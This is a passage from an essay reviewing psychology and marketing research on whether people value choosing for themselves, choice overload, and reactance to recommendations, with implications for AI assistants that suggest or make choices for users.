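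The average value of choosing, v, was about −1.2 percent, so people would on average give up roughly 10 cents on a 10-euro lottery to avoid one more choice. But v ranged from −11 to 8 percent for the middle 95 percent of people, and the fitted curve implies that an estimated 41 percent had a positive value of choosing. Each participant made only one such decision, so the experiment can't show which of them like to choose.

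Impatience doesn't seem to explain the result, which barely changed when Grüner and Rohde left out the fastest quarter of participants. Carelessness may explain some of it. A person who clicks at random will pick the single lottery half the time in the two-stage version, but any given lottery only a third of the time in the one-stage version. Some participants were clearly confused or careless, since 39 percent of the one-stage group still picked A or B when the researchers added a fourth lottery that was plainly better than both. Random clicking could account for the whole shift only if about four in five people did it, which is implausible. But the average is so close to zero that even a moderate amount of random clicking would matter, so the variation between people is probably the more reliable finding.

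Le Lec and Tarroux reached a more negative result in *On attitudes to choice* (2020), which Grüner and Rohde describe. Participants stated what they would pay for access to various sets of media websites, knowing they would later pick one site from the set. A random draw then determined which set they could buy and at what price, so it was in their interest to answer honestly. On average, they valued a set less than its best website alone. Only 25 to 30 percent placed a positive value on choosing. Grüner and Rohde suggest that some participants may have feared picking badly later, or used a rough shortcut to price the larger sets because they had so many to price.

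### Why do the results disagree?

Hypothetical stakes may be part of the explanation, but they can't be the main one, because Bartling and colleagues and Owens and colleagues paid real money and still found that people valued control. In an earlier experiment with imaginary casino bets, Bown, Read and Summers used nearly the same arrangement of a single option and a pair, and people favoured the pair. An extra choice may simply be more entertaining when nothing depends on the answer.

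It seems to matter more who decides if the participant doesn't. In those two experiments, giving up control meant depending on another person's decision or answer. In the German experiment, participants could avoid a comparison by taking a single lottery whose exact payoffs they could see, so they kept the final say. Read this way, the results are compatible: many people will pay to keep authority over a decision, and many will also pay a little to avoid the work of making it. No single experiment here varied both who had authority and how much work the decision took, so this is an inference from comparing different studies.

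This would favour an assistant that suggests an option over one that acts without asking. If the assistant proposes booking the man's usual table and he can see what he is agreeing to, his position is much like that of someone shown the single lottery. If it has already booked the table, he is more like someone who has handed over a decision, except that he never agreed to do so. Grüner and Rohde picked their single lottery at random, and they expect that people would like a personalised one even more. That is plausible, but a personalised option also shows the recipient that someone has been studying them, which was not part of the experiment.

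The number and difficulty of the options probably matter too. Munuera and colleagues' participants chose between only two images and already knew which was better, so choosing was almost effortless. The lotteries required people to weigh risk against return. Patall and colleagues found the largest benefit with three to five options per choice, although the differences were not quite significant. Very large sets of options cause other problems.

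What people pay to choose for themselves may also be a poor measure of what is good for them. Botti and colleagues describe a "choice is better" rule of thumb, which leads people to prefer choosing even when they know its drawbacks and end up less satisfied. Someone may insist on picking the restaurant and then enjoy the evening no more than if a friend had picked it.

### Who wants to choose, and when?

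In each of these experiments, some people went against the majority. Munuera and colleagues' 58 participants liked choosing as a group, but 17 of them did not favour the free option overall. The preference also seems fairly stable, since people who chose the free option in one of their experiments tended to do so in another. Some participants avoided the free option when a wrong pick would have guaranteed no reward, even though they rarely picked wrong.

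These people are harder to identify in advance. Grüner and Rohde found that participants on the political right were about seven percentage points more likely than the rest to prefer the single lottery. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity and creativity, were also more likely to prefer it, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who said that working independently was very important to them were no less likely to take the single lottery. An assistant that asked new users whether they value their independence might therefore learn very little about whether they want to choose for themselves.

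The purpose of a choice may be a better guide to how much people value making it. Botti and McGill found that choosing raises satisfaction with things people want for pleasure, but not with things they want for use. In Botti and colleagues' account, a choice made for pleasure expresses the chooser's own taste, whereas a choice made for use has a right answer that is determined by something outside the chooser, so people feel less free making it and gain less from it. André and colleagues add that the comparison for pleasurable products was with an expert's choice, so expertise did not make up for the loss of choice. This suggests that a person would miss choosing a film more than choosing a printer cable, even if the assistant were equally good at both. But the same purchase can serve either purpose, since one person may have looked forward to a Friday dinner all week while another just needs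 to eat before catching a train.

Culture also matters, and the best-known evidence is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999. They gave word puzzles to American schoolchildren. Some children chose which puzzles to do, some heard that the experimenter had chosen for them, and some heard that their mother had. Patall and colleagues calculated how much choosing increased the time that children later spent on the puzzles, in standard deviations:

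| Children | Compared with the experimenter's choice | Compared with their mother's choice |
|---|---|---|
| European American | +2.58 | +2.74 |
| Asian American | +1.15 | −1.06 |

The European American children disliked both kinds of imposed choice. The Asian American children also preferred their own choice to a stranger's, but they were most motivated when they believed their mother had chosen. Averaging their two results misleadingly makes choosing appear to have no effect (0.01).

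These effects are enormous for psychology, and each comparison rests on about 35 children. Patall and colleagues treated the largest as outliers and reduced them before averaging. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the pattern is useful because it suggests that who chooses can reverse the effect. It isn't obvious whether an assistant is more like the mother or the experimenter. It may know a lot about the user, as a mother does about her child, but it is also the product of a company the user has never met.

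The differences aren't simply between East and West. Ferreira and colleagues found that both Japanese and French participants valued control. People also differ within countries. In research that Botti and colleagues review, middle-class European Americans rated a pen lower when someone had assigned it to them than when they had chosen it, while working-class European Americans did not. Chinese adolescents who followed their parents' advice did not feel less autonomous as long as they valued the advice and didn't feel forced to take it. This fits self-determination theory, in which a person can endorse a choice someone else has made.

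### The plants in the nursing home

The most famous evidence that choice matters is a nursing home experiment that Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported in 1976. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives and received a plant to look after. Residents on another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after their plants. According to André and colleagues, the first group became more alert, more active and generally better off, and the second did not.

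The study became famous because a follow-up 18 months later found that 7 of 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other. But Rodin and Langer later published a correction to an error in their statistical test. When calculated correctly, the difference falls short of the usual standard of significance, so chance could well have produced it.

The design has other limits. Langer and Rodin assigned the two treatments to whole floors, so a good nurse on one floor could have affected the result. They also combined a talk about responsibility, a plant and some small decisions, so nobody can tell which of these helped. Looking after a plant every day is also rather different from choosing one.

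Even if the benefit was real, it may not carry over to assistants. Nursing-home residents in the 1970s had very little say over their days, and a little more could have meant a lot to them. The man with the Friday booking makes dozens of decisions a day, and would probably notice losing one much less.

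## When is it a relief not to choose?

The Germans in the lottery experiment would give up only about 10 cents, on average, to avoid one more choice. But three coin tosses are fairly easy to compare. Some choices involve dozens of options, and in others every option is bad. If choosing makes people worse off in such cases, an assistant that chooses for them may help them, even if it somewhat weakens their sense of autonomy.

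### Twenty-four jams

Choice overload is when having too many options leads people to make worse decisions, feel less satisfied or not decide at all. The best-known evidence comes from *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), for which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a Californian supermarket and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60 percent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one, but only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

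These figures may exaggerate the effect, because 24 jams could have attracted curious people who were never going to buy any. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, prefer to count everyone who walked past, which still gives a large difference, 2 percent against 12.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). When participants could take their payment in chocolates or money, 12 percent of those who had seen 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of those who had seen six.

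Other researchers had trouble getting the same results. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with about 500 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload, and Rainer Greifeneder found none with chocolates. With Peter Todd, they then collected every experiment they could find. Their paper, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants, who typically chose from around 7 options or around 34. The average effect of the larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations toward overload (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

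Results varied widely around the average. The jam study had an effect of 0.77, and some experiments found equally large benefits from having more options. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. People who were experts or already knew what they liked did better with more options, relative to everyone else, by about half a standard deviation. Published studies also found more overload than unpublished ones.

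Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The options are hard to compare.
- The task itself is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People mainly want to spend little effort on the decision.

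Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. The first is good evidence against the idea that more options generally make people worse off. The second gives reasonable grounds to expect overload in particular circumstances, though it can't show how common they are. Neither average describes ordinary life, because researchers picked the situations they tested. Iyengar and Lepper, for example, used exotic products so that people could not choose an old favourite.

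The man with the usual Friday table is therefore unlikely to suffer from choice overload. He knows what he likes, so a hundred new restaurants in town would hardly bother him. He would be much more vulnerable on a work trip, tired and hungry in a strange city, with no idea what he felt like eating. But Gal and Simonson expect prediction to be hardest in situations like that.

### Is overload more common than the averages suggest?

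Dean and colleagues argue that most experiments use far too weak a test. Researchers usually check whether people buy less from a larger set of options. But someone choosing sensibly should buy much more often from a larger set, since it is more likely to contain something they like.

The jam study illustrates the difference. Suppose each shopper has the same small chance, p, of wanting any particular jam enough to buy it, and that liking one jam has no bearing on liking another. If 12 percent buy from a set of six, p must be about 2 percent. With 24 jams, the share of shoppers who find at least one they want should then be:

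1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

If a shopper's interest in each of the 24 jams were independent of their interest in the others, about 38 percent of shoppers should have bought one. If only 20 percent had, many shoppers would apparently have given up, but the usual test would have counted the result as a success for variety. The 38 percent estimate is probably too high, because a person who dislikes jam will not want any of the 24, but the usual test can still miss shoppers who give up.

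Dean and colleagues tested it on 1,832 people recruited online. In each round, participants could keep $3.50 or switch to another amount, written out in words as a sum to add up. Some rounds had one or two alternatives and others had all twelve. Adding alternatives should never make people more likely to keep the $3.50, so the share who keep it when there are twelve should be no higher than the *lowest* share in any of the smaller sets. Earlier studies compared it with one small set or with the average. The lowest of many noisy measurements will be too low partly by chance, so the researchers corrected for that.

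On average, people kept the $3.50 more often in the small sets, so the usual comparison would probably have missed the overload. The stricter test detected it even with two alternatives, when people kept the $3.50 more often than their choices with a single alternative implied.

This is persuasive evidence that people give up on tedious comparisons sooner than researchers had thought. It is weaker evidence about choosing dinner or a film, because adding up sums is just work, whereas some people look forward to reading a menu.

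*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to what an assistant does. The experiment included 1.6 million customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, when a customer asked a seller about a product but did not buy it within five minutes, Alibaba sent a follow-up message. The message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones picked by an algorithm.

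Customers were most likely to buy something when a message showed two products. Purchases fell when it showed three or four, and Long and colleagues attribute up to 64 percent of the fall to people not clicking on anything. The fall was larger for expensive products and during the working week, and smaller for clothes.

Nobody had asked for these personalised suggestions, and even three were too many. But Alibaba measured purchases, which matter more to a seller than to a customer. Someone who looked at four expensive gadgets and bought none may have been better off. The best number of options also seems to depend heavily on the task. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, asked 240 students to imagine buying a mug from a set of between 4 and 24, and satisfaction was highest with 12.

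### Why better recommendations can be harder to choose from

Good recommendations may not relieve overload. They remove the options a person would never want, but the remaining options are close in quality, which can make it hard to choose between them.

In *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (2010), Bollen and colleagues found that people considered a list of twenty highly recommended films more attractive than a list of five, but also harder to choose from. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the longer list did not leave people more satisfied with the film they chose.

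Better recommendations can make choosing harder. Suppose a mediocre recommender shows a woman twenty films, and she would enjoy three of them. She can reject the other seventeen at a glance. A better recommender shows her twenty films she would enjoy. Now she can't reject any of them quickly, the films differ less, and whichever she picks, she gives up nineteen good alternatives.

Madadi Asl and colleagues offer a way to put a number on this. They describe a person's preferences by how likely the person is to pick each option, and define:

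effective information = log₂ N − H

N is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the choice, which measures in bits how uncertain the person's pick is. If all options are equally likely, H is at its maximum, log₂ N, and effective information is zero. If she would pick one of four films with a probability of 70 percent and each of the others with 10 percent, H is about 1.36 bits and effective information is about 0.64. If a better recommender replaces them with four films that she is equally likely to pick, effective information falls to zero.

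Madadi Asl and colleagues treat effective information as a measure of satisfaction, which seems wrong, because four equally appealing films score zero whether they are wonderful or terrible. Their experiment also measured satisfaction poorly. It asked students whether they would have bought the mug they ranked first, which is closer to measuring certainty than pleasure. But the formula does measure how clearly one option stands out, so it captures the problem with a list of close matches.

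If all twenty films are about equally good, she can pick one at random and lose almost nothing. People evidently find even this hard, which is a good argument for letting an assistant pick, since it could hardly make a bad choice.

Recommenders can also make choosing easier by varying the list. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (Bollen and colleagues, 2017) suggests deliberately including some weaker recommendations to add variety. In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists* (2011), Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues instead made the films on a list differ more from one another while keeping the list about equally attractive overall. People found the more varied lists easier to choose from. Deciding between a thriller and a comedy is presumably easier than deciding between two thrillers.

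Cutting the list to one option can go too far. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people who received only one, and appeared more likely to do an exercise. In the Alibaba experiment, two products also did better than one.

A shopper who feels overwhelmed may not always want somebody else to decide, and some relief may be possible without taking any options away. *Choose as Much as You Wish* (Fasolo, Misuraca and Reutskaja, 2023) describes an Italian basketball shop that put up posters in alternate weeks telling customers to choose any products they wanted. Customers in those weeks were slightly more satisfied with their purchases, at 6.87 out of 7 against 6.72. Only 148 customers answered the survey, and nearly all were very happy with or without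 the posters. But an online experiment with 669 people also found that such a message raised satisfaction, more than a similar one that did not emphasise freedom, and traced the improvement to a greater feeling of freedom.

### When every option is bad

People can also be relieved not to be responsible for a decision. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) studied parents whose babies had died in intensive care. In France, doctors decided whether to withdraw life support, while in the United States, doctors offered the option and the parents had to make the final decision.

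According to André and colleagues' summary of the interviews, the French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief than the American parents. Most were grateful to the doctors for deciding, but some wished they had been more involved. The American parents felt more guilt, blamed themselves more and often doubted that they had made the right decision. They were also angry at the medical staff for forcing the decision on them.

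France and the United States also differ in other ways, including how people pay for care and what they expect from doctors, and interviews with bereaved parents can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of who makes the decision. Still, the explanation is plausible. André and colleagues point out that feeling responsible for a decision lets people take pride in it if it's good, but also makes them feel guilty if it's bad.

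This makes it less clear that an assistant does better to offer than to act. An assistant that offers and then waits for a yes is doing what the American doctors did. It spares people the work of finding the options, but leaves them responsible for the result. Suppose an assistant notices that a woman's work deadline clashes with a visit to her father and proposes cancelling the visit. If she presses yes, she bears the guilt for cancelling it.

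Acting without asking probably wouldn't relieve her of much guilt either. The French doctors could take over responsibility because they had expertise and a recognised duty to decide, and others could hold them to account. She set up the assistant herself and could have told it never to change family visits. She might blame herself for that, or be angry that software had cancelled on her father, or both.

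André and colleagues mention that a diner can enjoy chocolate cake without guilt if the restaurant has run out of healthy desserts, since the diner didn't really choose the cake. An assistant that orders cake because the diner always orders it provides a poorer excuse, because its prediction, unlike the shortage, depends on the diner's character. Scanlon's Sophie would have had the same problem if the guard had chosen for her by predicting her choice.

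### Letting a program choose

Most purchases are neither tragic nor overwhelming, and companies have long hoped to make them for customers. Sunstein uses the term "predictive shopping" for a system in which a seller sends people things it expects them to want, and charges them, before they order. Amazon patented a method of "anticipatory package shipping" in 2013. Whether people find such services a relief depends partly on how much trouble mistakes cause them. If ordering detergent takes five minutes, and returning a wrong parcel and reordering takes thirty, the customer saves time only if the seller is right more than five times in six.

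In the research poster *Choice in the Digital Age*, Demirdag, Shu and Chen compared choosing with letting an algorithm choose. In one study, 2,000 people imagined getting a reusable water bottle from a vending machine. Those who imagined choosing the bottle were a little less excited about it than those who imagined receiving one (averages of 3.65 and 3.86, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation).

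In another study, people imagined taking an Uber. Those who picked their own driver would tip less than those whose driver the app had picked. They would also pay slightly less for the ride, though that difference was not quite significant. The choosers would pay more when they had information about the drivers, perhaps because it gave them something to base the choice on. In a third study, people who imagined picking an electric scooter were less satisfied than people who imagined getting one without choosing, whether or not the scooters were identical.

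These results are suggestive, but nobody took a ride or received a bottle. Uber passengers are also used to the app assigning a driver, so being asked to choose one may have felt odd, and choosing between people is more awkward than choosing between cars. The studies also don't separate the effect of an accurate prediction from the effect of not having to choose. Demirdag and colleagues planned to test this by telling people that the algorithm picked at random. If people were just as pleased with a random pick, accuracy would have little to do with their relief.

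When participants had to account for their decision to a friend, the effect reversed, and choosers gave larger tips than people who had not chosen. A choice that someone else will judge probably has more of what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, which helps to explain when people want to choose for themselves.

Netflix provides an imperfect test outside the laboratory. In 2016 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, hoped that the company would one day show viewers "exactly the right film or TV show for your mood" as soon as they opened Netflix. In 2021 Netflix introduced a button called Play Something, which started a film or series that its recommendation system had picked. It removed the button in 2023 because few people used it.

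The low use shows that most viewers, on most evenings, did not think the button was worth pressing. This is evidence against the idea that people long to be free of choosing, but it doesn't show that they valued choosing for its own sake. A viewer who wanted the next episode of a series had already chosen. Others may have expected a poor pick, and it takes longer to discover that a film is bad by watching it than by reading its description. Viewers who couldn't decide also had to remember the button.

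Low use also doesn't show whether the people who pressed the button had a better or worse evening than they would have had browsing. To learn that, Netflix would have needed to start a film for some undecided viewers, leave others to browse, and later ask both groups how they liked what they watched. Netflix still uses predictions to decide which titles to show people and in what order, and viewers choose from those titles.

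### Wanting the choice and regretting it

People's preferences before a choice are a poor guide to how they will feel after it. Shoppers gathered around the 24 jams but bought very few. People enjoyed choosing from 30 chocolates but liked the one they chose less than people with fewer options did. In a survey by Demirdag and colleagues, people were on average indifferent about choosing their Uber driver, but in the later experiment those who did not choose seemed happier with the ride.

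André and colleagues describe two reasons for the gap. People think about the better option they might find but overlook the time and worry of looking for it. They also imagine having each option as they compare them, and so become attached to things they will have to give up. A couple who spend an hour picturing themselves in three holiday cottages may book the best one and still feel they have lost the other two.

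If so, an assistant would give the couple the most relief by choosing before they had seen the list. But if people feel autonomous only when their own thoughts cause what happens, choosing then would also weaken their sense of autonomy the most.

A company that asks users whether they want to choose will therefore learn little about how satisfied they would be if it chose for them. Demirdag and colleagues rightly draw that lesson, but later satisfaction shouldn't be the only measure. The French parents apparently coped better than the American ones, yet some still wished they had had more say. They were not necessarily wrong about how that would have felt, because a parent can want a part in such a decision while expecting it to make the grief worse.

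## Do accurate suggestions provoke resistance?

People can be better off when someone else chooses for them and still resent it. The usual explanation is reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the theory, people resist pressure on their freedom, even pressure towards something they like. In principle, then, even a perfect suggestion could provoke resistance, but most of the experiments suggest that a poor one is much more likely to do so.

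### How reactance works

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes reactance in four steps. First, a person has a freedom, something they know they could do and feel able to do. Something then threatens that freedom by limiting or eliminating it. The threat produces reactance, an unpleasant state in which the person wants the freedom back. Finally, the person tries to restore it. The most direct way is to do what someone discouraged, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. People may also turn hostile towards whoever made the threat, or find the discouraged option more attractive.

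Suppose the assistant tells the man with the usual Friday table that he should eat at the Vietnamese restaurant tonight. He knows he could eat elsewhere, and the message puts slight pressure on that freedom, so he gets irritated and a pizzeria he hasn't thought about for months starts to look appealing. If it has never occurred to him to eat anywhere else on a Friday, the theory predicts no reactance, because he isn't aware of a freedom that the message could threaten.

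Reactance is stronger when the threat is more severe, when people think someone is trying to persuade them, and when the wording is controlling ("must" rather than "perhaps"). Sources with power or expertise also tend to seem more threatening. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who felt safe and certain reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted to it much as they did to a supportive one. So a tired traveller with no idea what to eat might welcome a firm suggestion that the Friday regular would resent. Two of these researchers have also proposed that reactance makes people more sensitive to the next threat. If so, one pushy message from an assistant could make people less receptive to several harmless ones after it.

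Early researchers inferred reactance from boomerang effects. Most now ask people about their anger and negative thoughts, and a few record heart rates. Other questionnaires measure how prone a person is to reactance in general, though psychologists disagree about whether these capture a distinct trait. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, note that measuring anger and counterarguments doesn't establish whether reactance is a motive to restore freedom. This is a problem for research on suggestion accuracy, because a useless suggestion can annoy people without threatening their freedom, and researchers using the usual scales may mistake the annoyance for reactance.

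Brehm thought that people could show reactance even when told to do what they already wanted to do. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) retells his example of Mr. Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday, Mrs. Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He would probably have played anyway, but now he would rather be in the workshop. The example is invented, but it illustrates what the theory implies, which is that Mrs. Smith's order would have provoked him whether or not it matched his plans.

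### Advice against a good granola bar

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania to see how people respond when unrequested advice contradicts their first impression. In the first, 130 students read about four possible granola bars. Bar A tasted better and had fewer calories than bar D, and bar C had the same advantages over bar B, so nearly everyone chose A or C.

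Before choosing, each student read a strong recommendation for or against either C or B, from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a stranger at a taste test in a shopping mall. The stranger's advice made no clear difference. But when the magazine advised against C, 93 percent of students chose it, compared with 71 percent when the magazine recommended it. Praise for the inferior bar B also backfired, and 87 percent then chose C. Students were much happier with the experience of deciding when the magazine praised C than when it criticised C (8.8 against 4.7 on a ten-point scale).

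The other three experiments tested whether reactance was the reason. In the second, some of the 90 students believed they would get the bar they chose if they won a sample, while the others expected a random bar and so had no real choice to defend. In the third, 119 students also filled in a questionnaire about how prone they were to reactance. The fourth repeated this with 99 students, three small cars and advice from *Car and Driver* magazine.

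| Students who received a magazine's advice | Chose the option when the magazine recommended it | Chose it when the magazine advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: all | 71% | 93% |
| Experiment 2: real choice | 65% | 95% |
| Experiment 2: random bar | 75% | 44% |
| Experiment 3: more prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
| Experiment 3: less prone | 63% | 36% |
| Experiment 4 (cars): more prone | 47% | 92% |
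| Experiment 4 (cars): less prone | 53% | 52% |

The backlash appeared among students who had a real choice and were prone to reactance, as the theory predicts. Students who defied the magazine were typically less satisfied and found the decision harder, even though in the second experiment they were unusually confident that they had chosen correctly.

If good advice provokes resistance, students prone to reactance should have avoided the recommended option more than other students did. In the table, they chose it slightly less often, by 9 percentage points for the granola bar and 6 for the car, but the groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance.

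On this evidence, people resist wrong suggestions more than right ones. That counts against the simple claim that accuracy harms people's sense of autonomy. An assistant that gets better at predicting what its user likes will make fewer of the suggestions that people resist most.

The experiments don't show that good advice is better than no advice, because every student received some. When the advice came from the stranger, whom students seem to have ignored, about 60 percent chose bar C. When the magazine advised against C, 93 percent chose it. The increase must have come from students who would otherwise have chosen another bar, nearly always A. The magazine's advice fitted the choice they were about to make, yet they switched to C, rather like Mr. Smith. They may have liked both bars and resented hearing an expert dismiss one of them. With about 16 students per group, chance may explain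 part of the increase.

Timing matters as well. The students had already formed an impression when the advice arrived, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubt that their results apply to advice that comes earlier. If the assistant makes its dinner suggestion at four o'clock, before the man has thought about dinner, he has no first impression for it to contradict. The suggestion might therefore avoid reactance, though he could also feel less that he had chosen.

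A suggestion can match what people would endorse and still contradict their first impression, as when an assistant suggests cooking at home to a man who wants to eat out but has promised himself to spend less on restaurants. Fitzsimons and Lehmann asked how people would react to a recommendation of fruit when they want a candy bar, but did not test this. An assistant that tries to serve people's better intentions may well meet more resistance than one that caters to their habits.

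Finally, only the expert provoked a backlash. An assistant that has been right for months may come to seem like an expert, so people could resist its rare mistakes more strongly than those of an assistant they don't take seriously. No one has tested this, but if it is true, accuracy makes resistance rarer but stronger.

### Getting the film you wanted

Magazines are not much like an assistant, but *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Autonomy In Streaming Platforms* (Gonçalves, Costa Pinto and colleagues, 2023) came closer by varying whether an AI tool's choice matched what people wanted. The researchers asked 323 Netflix users to imagine that a new tool offered them two titles. One group could choose between them. The others said which they preferred, then learned that the tool was assigning them a title to balance the number of viewers. The tool assigned some of them their preferred title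 and the rest the other one.

Satisfaction with the tool averaged 6.9 out of 9 among people who chose a title, 6.7 among those who were given the title they preferred, and 6.2 among those who were given the other one. Only the last group was clearly less satisfied than the choosers. People seemed not to mind losing the choice much, as long as they got the title they wanted.

This is weaker support for accurate prediction than it looks. The tool didn't predict anything, since participants had just said what they wanted, and the reason it gave had nothing to do with their taste. When asked how free they had been to decide, people who were assigned a title answered only slightly differently from those who chose one, so they barely noticed the loss of choice. And Gonçalves and colleagues measured satisfaction, which can stay high even when people feel some reactance.

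### When a close fit feels creepy

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from marketing emails. *Getting too personal* (White and colleagues, 2008) found that highly personalised emails provoked reactance and made people less willing to click when the sender did not explain why the offer fitted them. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*, some emails contained little more than a name and home town, while others mentioned details such as reading or cooking preferences. The recipients were students who had volunteered the information themselves. Chief Marketer's *The Legend of How Because Ruined a Mailing* quotes one email that included the phrase "As an action movie fan, we thought you'd be interested".

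But White and colleagues varied how much an email revealed about what the sender knew, which is closer to disclosure than to accuracy. An email can mention that someone loves action films and still offer them something they don't want. Reactance appeared mainly among people who saw little use in the service, which suggests that accurate offers provoke less resistance. White said that if an offer was valuable and the email justified it, the amount of personal information made no difference.

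Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019), in *How Can They Know That?*, looked at accuracy more directly. They asked 171 people to imagine nine recommendations for films, hotels or health and rate how creepy each would be on a five-point scale. Some recommendations matched the person's wishes exactly. Some had an unclear cause, such as those related to something the person had just been talking about. Others appeared on a different device or platform from the one the person had been using.

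Participants found recommendations with an unclear cause the creepiest, at 3.64. They found exact matches mildly creepy, at 2.86, and recommendations that crossed platforms slightly less so, at 2.67. Torkamaan and colleagues had no inexact matches for comparison, so they couldn't test whether accuracy itself made a recommendation creepier. In written answers, some participants also complained about recommendations that were wrong, such as ones based on a need they had already met.

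Creepiness and reactance are different, but they are easy to confuse, partly because people in this study tended to associate creepiness with not being in control. People worried about privacy object to what others know about them or how they found it out, and may object even if nobody uses the information. Reactance is an objection to pressure on a choice, and it can occur even when the source of the pressure has no information about the person, like the magazine in the granola bar experiments.

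The remedies differ too. If the man is worried about how much the assistant knows, deleting some of his data might help, but wording the restaurant suggestion more politely won't. If he feels pushed, the assistant can keep his data and change how it speaks to him. Rosenberg and colleagues report that phrases such as "but you are free to refuse" can reduce reactance, although such reminders can backfire when the message was already gentle.

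Experiments often mix the desire to protect one's freedom to choose with the desire not to be watched. The McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* describes research in which personalised ads nearly doubled people's sense of being under surveillance. Each extra point of reactance went with a drop of about half a point in willingness to buy, on a seven-point scale. These figures leave it unclear which of the two desires people were acting on.

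Krause and Groeppel-Klein (2025) separated fit from privacy better by keeping the personalisation of an ad the same and varying only where the data behind it came from. Any difference in people's reactions must come from the source of the data, since the ad fits equally well in every case. To isolate accuracy, a researcher would need to vary how well a suggestion fits while using the same data.

### Accurate recommendations for people who are browsing

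One shopping experiment seems to show that accuracy provokes reactance. *The Impact of Types of Recommendation System on User Satisfaction* (2024) reports that accurate recommendations bothered people who were browsing but not people who knew what they wanted. The participants were 184 South Korean students who imagined buying a camera online. In the scenario, half had decided on a Sony camera from a particular series for making video blogs, while the others wanted a camera for a trip but had no model in mind.

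Each student then saw one of two pages with eight recommendations. The "accurate" page had seven Sony cameras, six of them from that series, and one similar camera from Panasonic. The "diverse" page had several brands and included disposable cameras, lenses and camera rentals. Students who wanted the Sony were more satisfied with the accurate page, and their reactance did not differ clearly between the pages. Students who were browsing were less satisfied with the accurate page and felt more reactance to it.

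However, the researchers called recommendations "accurate" when they were similar to one another. The recommendations were also accurate in the ordinary sense for the student who wanted the Sony, but not for the student going on a trip, since nothing suggested that this student wanted a Sony, let alone one for video blogs. A page with several kinds of camera was probably a better prediction of what that student might like. So the results are mostly consistent with the granola bar study, since people resisted suggestions that didn't suit them.

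A page with only one kind of camera may also make browsers feel that the shop has already decided for them. An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants could avoid this by suggesting a few different things. That should also make choosing easier, as Willemsen and colleagues found with films. But the students who saw the camera pages didn't have to choose or buy anything, so it is unclear how long their irritation would have lasted.

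### "Based on your last purchases"

If people dislike not knowing where a suggestion came from, telling them might help. Weidig and Kuehnl (2023) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Improving the effectiveness of personalized recommendations through attributional cues*. In the first, 296 people imagined shopping for a tablet at an online shop they had often used. Some read that the recommendations were based on their own purchases and account information, some read that they came from similar customers' purchases, and some got no explanation.

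Participants then rated how much the recommendations reflected something about themselves, which Weidig and Kuehnl call self-attribution. Ratings averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale when the shop mentioned their own data, 3.5 when it mentioned similar customers, and 2.9 when it gave no explanation. Participants who gave higher ratings trusted the recommendations more and felt somewhat less reactance.

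Weidig and Kuehnl conclude that mentioning customers' own data reduces reactance, but their evidence is indirect. They varied the explanation and found that it raised self-attribution, but self-attribution was only correlated with reactance, and fairly weakly. This correlation may arise because people who like a recommendation are more willing to see themselves in it. Directly comparing reactance with and without the explanation would be more convincing.

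The second experiment also varied accuracy. The 343 participants imagined wanting an all-inclusive holiday in Greece, and a travel site recommended either that or trips to Dublin and Iceland:

| Explanation | Self-attribution when the site recommended Greece | When it recommended Dublin and Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Customer's own data | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Similar customers' data | 3.3 | 2.7 |

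People saw more of themselves in accurate recommendations, whatever the explanation. This self-attribution was associated with lower reactance, which is some indirect evidence that accurate suggestions provoke less resistance. Accurate recommendations felt less personal when the explanation mentioned similar customers than when there was no explanation, perhaps because people who get exactly what they wanted don't like being told they are typical.

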